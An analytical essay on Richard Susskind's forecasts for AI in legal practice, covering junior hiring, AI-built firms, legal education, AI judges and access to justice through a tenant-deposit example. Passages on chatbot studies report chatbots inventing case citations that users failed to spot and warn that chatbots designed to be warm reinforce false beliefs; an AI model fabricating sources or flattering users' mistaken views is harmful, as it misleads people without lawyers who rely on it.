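If AI does the work at the base of the pyramid, firms should need fewer juniors. Many people say this has begun. Tuke (2026), in *Broken Ladder*, describes the start of a "junior cull" in Britain, and Shuchman, in *Big Law May Be Training AI Better Than Its Associates*, writes that firms from Australia to the United States are hiring fewer entry-level lawyers. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, told law teachers in April 2026 that AI was already reducing recruitment, but gave no figures.

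Elite American firms are behaving as if juniors were scarce. Roberts and Wilkins found that at least fifteen of the top 100 firms were paying first-year students up to $50,000 to spend a summer on public interest work if they promised to join the firm the following summer. Some of these students had not yet sat an exam. Hiring may be falling at some firms while others compete for juniors, but a fall across the profession has not been firmly established. A count of trainee places over several years, by size of firm, would be better evidence than any of these remarks.

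### Firms built around AI

Some founders have started firms without the pyramid. Covenant, which has six lawyers, reviews the agreements that investors sign when they join a private fund, for roughly 90% less than the usual price. Norm Law recruited a chair, Mike Schmidtberger, who had led the executive committee of the large American firm Sidley Austin. Manifest OS builds and runs its own AI-based firms and refuses to sell its software to existing firms, because many of them depend on billing more hours.

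Carta, a software company that keeps records of who owns shares in private businesses, bought the British firm Avantia and turned it into Carta Law. English rules allow this, but most American states would forbid it. Avantia's founder, James Sutton, who has a firm to promote, told Cox (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) that firms like this could make up as much as 75% of the legal market in three years and eventually all of it. No single firm has much more than 1% of the world market today, and the newcomers have mostly begun with high-volume routine work, so this is the kind of short-term claim that Susskind has warned against for three years.

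Susskind correctly predicted in mid-2023 that AI would not transform legal services within two years. Many top firms had their best year ever in 2025, and they earned the money in the old way. This was the easier half of his prediction, because the legal profession changes slowly. He deserves more credit for saying that firms would first use AI to become more productive and profitable, as most of them did. The new competitors he expected have arrived a little early, although they are still small.

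### Training lawyers for the 1990s

Susskind told the American Arbitration Association that his biggest worry about the profession's survival is that most law schools ignore AI. He said they prepare students for "a 1990s version of legal practice", and that their subjects and methods have changed little since he was a student in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His host, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, had taught a class on generative AI to 15 students at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. She said nobody else at the school had access to any AI tools.

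The skills he wants taught are the ones that people need to build legal systems. Take a system that checks a company's supplier contracts:

- **Knowledge engineering** is getting what an experienced lawyer knows, such as which clauses are dangerous, into a form the system can use. Susskind and Capper did this for the law of latent damage.
- **Process analysis** means finding out where contracts come from and where they get stuck.
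- **Design thinking** starts from the sales staff who will use the system and what they are trying to do.
- **System design** is fitting the parts together.
- **Data science** covers measuring how often the system misses a bad clause.
- **Risk management** includes deciding which contracts a person should still read.

Employers have started to ask for some of this. Baker McKenzie now considers skill with AI when it hires lawyers and reviews their performance.

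Susskind will not promise that these skills are enough. He calls the idea of "future-proofing" a career incoherent, because the future is so uncertain. He says that when a sixteen-year-old who wants to be a lawyer like her mother starts work, the job will be nothing like her mother's. He recommends only staying flexible and being ready to retrain.

This is honest, but it fits poorly with his list. A student who takes up system design is betting that people will still design the systems. If AI can do a lawyer's work without supervision, it may well be able to do a knowledge engineer's work too. Susskind partly concedes this when he says that building and maintaining the systems will be a job for lawyers "for some time at least".

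### Training lawyers without AI

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, wants law schools and firms to protect some of what Susskind calls old-fashioned. In a November 2026 speech reported in *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), he argued that junior lawyers learn from their dull work. They read 50 cases and slowly get a sense of which ones matter. They make bad points and discover why they are bad. A firm that hands this work to AI may become more productive this year but have nobody with good judgement in ten years.

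He saw the same danger for judges. The courts might insist that a human check every judgment an AI system wrote, while doing away with the training that makes a human able to check it. He suggests that some lawyers may need to learn without AI, in protected periods when they research, draft and reason for themselves. He expects this to produce a smaller "expert cadre" who supervise the machines. He agrees with Susskind that the number of lawyers may fall sharply, but thinks each remaining lawyer will cost more to train.

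Clients used to pay for that training, without always noticing, when they paid for a junior's slow first attempts. Rules like Meta's are meant to stop this. A firm that bears the cost itself may lose the lawyer to a rival as soon as the training is finished, so every firm would prefer to let the others do the training. Thomson Reuters quotes Nick James, dean of law at Bond University in Australia, who expects the result to be a shortage of mid-level lawyers within three to five years. Law schools or regulators would probably need to require Lord Sales's plan, because firms have little reason to adopt it alone.

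Vos is more optimistic about demand for lawyers. In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, his speech to the law teachers, Vos (2026) said that lawyers will be needed "as much, if not more", though for different work. Clients already arrive with an answer from AI and want a lawyer to confirm it for a lower fee. He thinks people will also need help to understand and accept what machines advise or decide, because they reach conclusions much faster than people can absorb them.

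Susskind wants a complete rethink of legal education, with more on ethics, data protection and how to spot AI fakes. But he has had second thoughts about earlier suggestions that law students should learn coding or quantum computing, and he would keep contract, tort, crime, property and the other basic subjects. Without them, he says, a lawyer could not explain what AI has produced. He admits that it will be hard to teach legal analysis when AI does the groundwork. He is confident that somebody will find a way, but he doesn't propose one.

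### How long will AI need supervising?

Susskind and Lord Sales disagree less about teaching than about how long humans will need to check AI's legal work. Susskind expects most systems to work without human checks by the early 2030s. A student who began a three-year law degree in England in autumn 2026, and then did the usual two years of work experience, would qualify as a solicitor in about 2031. If Susskind is right, Lord Sales's experts will finish their training just as they become less needed. Vos's lawyers would be less affected, since a client may want a machine's answer explained even if the machine is never wrong.

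Training no supervisors would be a worse mistake, though, than training some whom nobody turns out to need. If the systems still make mistakes that only an expert would notice, producing those experts from scratch will take most of a decade. Unneeded supervisors will have spent years on skills with little market value, but the schools can stop training more of them. Training a small protected group is therefore a sensible precaution, even for someone who thinks Susskind is more likely right than wrong.

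Susskind's own plan also needs people trained in legal reasoning. Without attorneys who knew the right answers, for example, nobody could have scored the AI systems on Legal Research Bench. If a law school cut legal reasoning to make room for data science, it would leave his system builders without people who could test their systems.

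## Should AI settle disputes and help people who have no lawyer?

Many people with a legal problem never hire a law firm or see a judge, and Susskind thinks AI could help these people most. He told the American Arbitration Association that "will AI replace judges?" is not a very fruitful question. It leads people to picture a machine competing with a good judge on a hard case, and most expect the judge to win. He would rather ask whether people will get a different, AI-based way to settle disputes, and whether the state or the market will provide it. The state would answer to voters for such a system, while a company would answer to its owners and customers.

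He also distinguishes unmet legal need from poorly met need. Need is unmet when a person gets no help with a legal problem, usually because help costs too much. It is poorly met when lawyers or courts handle the problem, but too slowly, too expensively or out of proportion to what is at stake. For poorly met need, he accepts that people have to weigh the benefits of online and human methods. He sets a much lower standard for unmet need, because AI only has to improve on "the nothing they have just now". He does not think just any system would meet that standard, but he expects that systems soon will.

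The low bar is reasonable up to a point, because someone who can never afford a solicitor gains nothing from hearing that one would have done better. Susskind's host, McCormack, said that Michigan's courts decided three to four million cases a year when she was chief justice, and that most people in civil disputes had no lawyer.

### A tenant's deposit

"My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit," one person told a chatbot, in a conversation published in *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) by JUSTICE, a British law reform charity. Suppose the deposit is £900, the home is in England, and the landlord wants the money for a stained carpet. Four and a half hours of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour would cost the full £900, and the winner of a small claim cannot normally recover a lawyer's fees, so many tenants would give up the deposit.

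The message leaves out nearly everything an adviser would need, including the carpet's age, whether anyone photographed it when the tenant moved in, and whether the landlord put the deposit into an approved protection scheme within 30 days, as most private landlords must. If the landlord did not, a court can order them to pay the tenant a penalty of up to three times the deposit. A tenant who has never heard of this rule won't think to mention it, which is why Susskind hoped in 2023 for systems that question their users.

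People often leave out the facts of their situation when they ask a chatbot for legal help. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a study by Kuk and Harašta of 3,847 queries to a Czech legal chatbot. About 70% contained no facts about the person's situation, and only 3.4% came close to how a lawyer would have put the question.

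JusticeBot, a program in Québec, already asks landlords and tenants questions that take them through the legal tests one at a time, and shows them similar past cases. In surveys, 63% of users felt they understood their situation better. JusticeBot is closer to Susskind's latent damage program than to ChatGPT, so it doesn't invent cases, but it can't help outside its narrow field.

The next step is online resolution. England already has a version of this for tenants' deposits. Parliament made landlords protect deposits, and approved companies run the schemes. If both sides agree, an adjudicator decides the dispute free of charge from the documents they send in. An AI adjudicator could do this in minutes, with a person to hear objections. Where the scheme holds the money, it can pay the winner directly.

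Even a market solution needs the state's help, because most private systems hold no money and would need a court to make the loser pay. Kessler, in *Can AI be an arbitrator?*, thinks English arbitration law would probably not recognise an AI arbitrator's decision, though two parties could still agree by contract to let AI decide. According to TechYes' *Ai judges arbitration*, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator takes only disputes that rest on documents, and a person is involved at every stage, including the final award. Maclachlan (2026), in *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR?*, found that very few people were using fully automated arbitration.

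The last step is dispute avoidance, which Susskind called "preventative lawyering" in a recorded talk covered in the Law Society of Ireland's *AI could be ‘first level of ADR’, event hears* (2024). An app could get the landlord and tenant to photograph the rooms on the first day and remind the landlord of the 30-day deadline. Before the tenant left, it could show the landlord that a ten-year-old carpet has little value left to claim for. None of this needs very advanced AI. Finding somebody to pay for it is harder, since a landlord who expects to keep deposits does not want to be corrected.

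AI may also create disputes before it prevents any. With AI's help, a tenant who would have given up can now claim, which means more disputes but also more justice. Landlords who expect tenants to claim may then stop making deductions from deposits that they cannot defend. Susskind's prediction of fewer disputes depends on this deterrence eventually outweighing the increase in claims.

### Is it better than nothing?

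JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those, about one in six, had used a chatbot for help with it.

Only 6% of these users relied on the chatbot alone. The users as a group averaged 3.7 sources of help, including search engines, relatives and government websites, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes. Most of them therefore had other help, so their alternative to AI was not "nothing". They were also younger than the others and more likely to be male and in work, so the people Susskind most wants to help may be the least likely to use these tools.

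Bad advice can also be worse than none. A tenant who gets no advice may lose £900, but one who wrongly believes they can legally stop paying rent may lose the home. Sargeant describes a test, published by Ryan and Hardie in 2024, in which four chatbots answered questions about English law based on the work of a legal advice clinic. Only 13% of the first answers were correct, 25% were wrong in law, and 21% referred to the wrong country's law. Those chatbots are now obsolete, and newer models do much better on legal tests. But in the 2024 study the paid version of ChatGPT did far better than the free products, and people who cannot afford a lawyer are likely to use a free one.

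Users may not notice the mistakes. In another study that Sargeant describes, Hagan had 15 Americans use Google's Bard chatbot to deal with a fictional eviction notice. Bard gave some of them invented cases or irrelevant referrals, and they did not spot the errors. The participants' average trust in Bard still rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6.

Some of these errors reach the courts. By April 2026 there were at least 37 known cases in the UK in which people without lawyers had used AI to prepare documents, and Sargeant says false citations revealed the AI use. In an early example from 2023, Felicity Harber cited nine non-existent decisions in her appeal against a tax penalty. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false. Lawyers also submit false citations. In 2025 the High Court criticised a barrister who had cited five non-existent cases for a homeless man suing Haringey council.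 The figure of 37 excludes undetected false citations, and nobody has counted the people whom AI helped to make a good case.

More careful work can produce better tools. The developers of Beagle+, a legal information chatbot in British Columbia, say it was about 70% accurate on 42 difficult questions before its launch. After repeated corrections, they put its accuracy above 99% across 5,300 conversations lawyers had reviewed. Alaska's courts had more trouble with a chatbot for questions about dead people's estates. The team could not keep up with checking its answers to 91 test questions, so it cut the test to 16. Checking may therefore add a lot to the cost of an otherwise cheap tool for the public.

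Roger Smith, a columnist who writes about legal aid, made a broader criticism in *Tomorrow's lawyers* (2023), his review of the 2023 edition of Susskind's book of the same name. He thought Susskind was right on the big issues but expected that people would always need human advisers. On access to justice, he wrote that Susskind's "analysis proceeds at such speed that some problems are overlooked or oversimplified", a line quoted in New Law Journal's *Future law tech, access to justice & the need for humans* (2023).

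The conversations that JUSTICE collected support Smith. One person asked for a script to use on the phone with a bailiff, and another felt "lost and powerless" about possibly losing a job. A chatbot can write the script, but a frightened person may need somebody else to make the call. JUSTICE also warns that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs. Susskind could fairly reply that so many people get no help because there are too few human advisers.

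### The tsunami

Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes Susskind as the "lone voice" who long forecast AI's influence on the justice system. In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech given in Oxford, Briggs (2026) predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims by people without lawyers. AI can turn a rambling complaint into a passable claim in seconds, while court staff and judges need far longer just to read it. Before the pandemic the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. That surplus has gone, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will replace it. The new claimants could file their claims quickly and then wait years for a decision.

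AI may already be leading more people without lawyers to bring claims. JUSTICE points out that quarterly claims in the County Court rose by 30% between late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and late 2025, from 319,242 to 415,807. But it warns that AI may not be the cause, since 2022 was a low point and the courts were still recovering from Covid. Companies collecting debts also bring many of these claims in bulk, so the total is a poor measure of what people without lawyers are doing.

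Briggs thinks the courts will have to use AI to cope, and that using it only to summarise files and manage cases will not save nearly enough time. He therefore asks whether AI should decide some cases itself. He calls this a "democratic question", which the public should answer because it uses the courts and pays for them. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would want a human judge if they could lose their liberty, their home, access to their children or all their money. By this test, AI could decide the tenant's deposit claim but not an eviction from the same flat.

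Briggs believes that human judges are "mainly irreplaceable", and he worries that AI could take over their work without anyone deciding that it should. He asks whether a litigant has really had a human judge if an AI system plans and drafts the judgment and the judge only approves it. Like Lord Sales, he worries that judges who only review AI drafts would lose their skills.

The Legal Services Board (2026) consulted its panel of people who use legal services and found strong support for AI's potential to improve access to justice, along with a clear expectation that consumers would be protected. The public has said less about AI judges.

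Companies may offer these services before there is a public decision about them. *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) covers a report by the Law Society, which represents solicitors, warning that technology platforms could become the "new gatekeepers of justice". Their business models would then influence what people learn about their rights. The state has moved slowly. In 2016 Briggs recommended an online court to help people without lawyers set out their claims, with a committee to write its rules. Parliament did not legislate for the committee until 2022, and by May 2026 the committee had not issued any final rules.

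### Sumption and Birss

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, thinks AI should never replace human judges. In an article summarised in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he argues that judging requires empathy and a moral and emotional response as well as logic. He also says people will be less willing to accept a decision against them from a machine than from a human.

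Researchers could test that second claim, but the evidence so far is thin and mixed. Sargeant reports limited British evidence that even modest help from AI makes a process seem less fair. Some research abroad suggests that groups who already distrust the courts may see AI as a chance at fairer treatment. Most of these studies ask people about imagined cases, and people may react differently when they lose a real one.

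Sumption's objection is most convincing when legal needs are met, but poorly, because AI would then replace a judge the parties would otherwise have had. A tenant who would never have gone to court loses no human judge, though the landlord might object to AI deciding the dispute.

The judiciary's official position is closer to Sumption's than to Susskind's. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued a statement in October 2026, shortly before he was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls. *Judiciary to take “cautious but positive” approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that AI will support judges' decisions, not replace them. A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains "fully accountable". The courts' pilots have covered tasks such as transcription, summaries and chronologies, which Susskind would call automation. While this policy lasts,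 any AI that decides disputes without a human judge will have to come from outside the courts.

### Do judges give their real reasons?

A common objection to AI judging is that nobody can see how the system reached its decision. Susskind replies that judges are not entirely transparent either. He says they do not know what happened in their own brains, and that they often give "ostensible reasons" for a decision, which may not be their actual ones. He concludes that people should not expect more from machines than they get from humans. McCormack, who spent ten years reviewing the decisions of about a thousand judicial officers, agrees.

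He is probably right about judges' minds, but a judge's stated reasons are useful even if they don't reflect the judge's actual thinking. Suppose a judge decides against the tenant because the inventory lists the carpet as new. The tenant can appeal on the ground that it doesn't, or that the judge ignored the law on fair wear and tear. The appeal court asks whether the stated reasons support the decision, and doesn't need to know what else was on the judge's mind. In England, failure to give adequate reasons is itself a ground of appeal. A judge who behaves badly also faces discipline and can lose the job.

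Susskind could reply that an AI system can also write reasons, and that a human court could hear appeals against its decisions. That would answer much of the objection, provided somebody was also accountable for the system's mistakes. The tenant would probably not appeal over £900, whether a person or an AI system made the decision, because appeals cost money and usually need permission.

His comparison also leaves out scale. A judge with a hidden bias against tenants harms the tenants who appear in that courtroom, but one AI system could apply the same bias to every deposit dispute in the country. But researchers can also give an AI system the same case a thousand times and change only the tenant's name or age, which they could never do with a judge. Because this testing is possible, society can reasonably expect AI systems to be more transparent than judges.

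Outsiders often cannot check AI systems properly at present, because the companies that own the leading models do not let them inspect the models fully. Sargeant points out that these companies also change the models often, so a test passed in spring may be weak evidence about the system in use by winter.

### Trials, an institute and a special envoy

Susskind's most useful proposal is to test legal tools the way medical researchers test treatments. He complained to Legal IT Insider in late 2023 that many legal reforms had been "great ideas from impressive individuals" that nobody had analysed rigorously before launch. He wanted ways to assure the public that a system was "demonstrably better than nothing at all".

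In deposit disputes, researchers could offer an AI tool to a random half of 2,000 tenants and leave the rest to find help as they normally would. Six months later, they could compare how much money each group had recovered and how many in each had missed a deadline. Such trials are rare in law, and their results can be surprising. In one American trial, an offer of free help from Harvard law students made no clear difference to whether people won their unemployment benefit appeals.

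The charity Citizens Advice has come close to what Susskind wants. Several of its local offices helped develop Caddy, an AI assistant that drafts answers for their advisers. In a trial, each adviser's request went at random either to Caddy or to a human supervisor. But Sargeant found that the government's AI team had published only selected results, which covered the advisers but not the people they advised. Caddy has since spread to six local offices.

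Sargeant identified 45 AI tools in use or development in the justice system, and only seven had any public evaluation. Most evaluations measured speed, accuracy on narrow tasks or staff satisfaction. No British study had measured outcomes for people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process. Saving time can help people, since long delays are a large part of the courts' problems, but the time saved does not show whether, for example, a tenant got their money back.

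An average score can also hide worse results for some groups. An Australian tool for directing requests for free legal help to the right team scored 0.67 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 for older people. Trials of the kind Susskind wants would need to report results for each group.

Susskind also wants a national institute to develop legal technology, which he proposed in a speech at the Old Bailey in July 2023 (Legal IT Insider, *Susskind calls for new UK institute to innovate*). The independent, government-supported institute would study new technologies and build prototypes. He wanted it to help people without lawyers and to keep English law attractive for international trade. These aims could compete for money, because companies that choose English law for their contracts can pay for new tools, unlike tenants without lawyers. At the end of 2023 he said talks about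 the institute were continuing.

In July 2024 the Commonwealth appointed Susskind its special envoy for justice and AI. His role is to help its 56 member countries use AI to achieve equal access to justice for all by 2030 (Commonwealth Secretariat, *Commonwealth Secretary-General appoints Prof Richard Susskind Special Envoy for Justice and AI*, 2024).

Little has been published about what the role has produced. He gave the main speech at a London event in March 2025, where Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested that people might one day choose AI over judges (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2025). The Secretariat's online hub of news and guidance on AI in justice systems does not mention him. The 2030 deadline is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast, since a year after his appointment he said that real disruption of the law would come in the 2030s.
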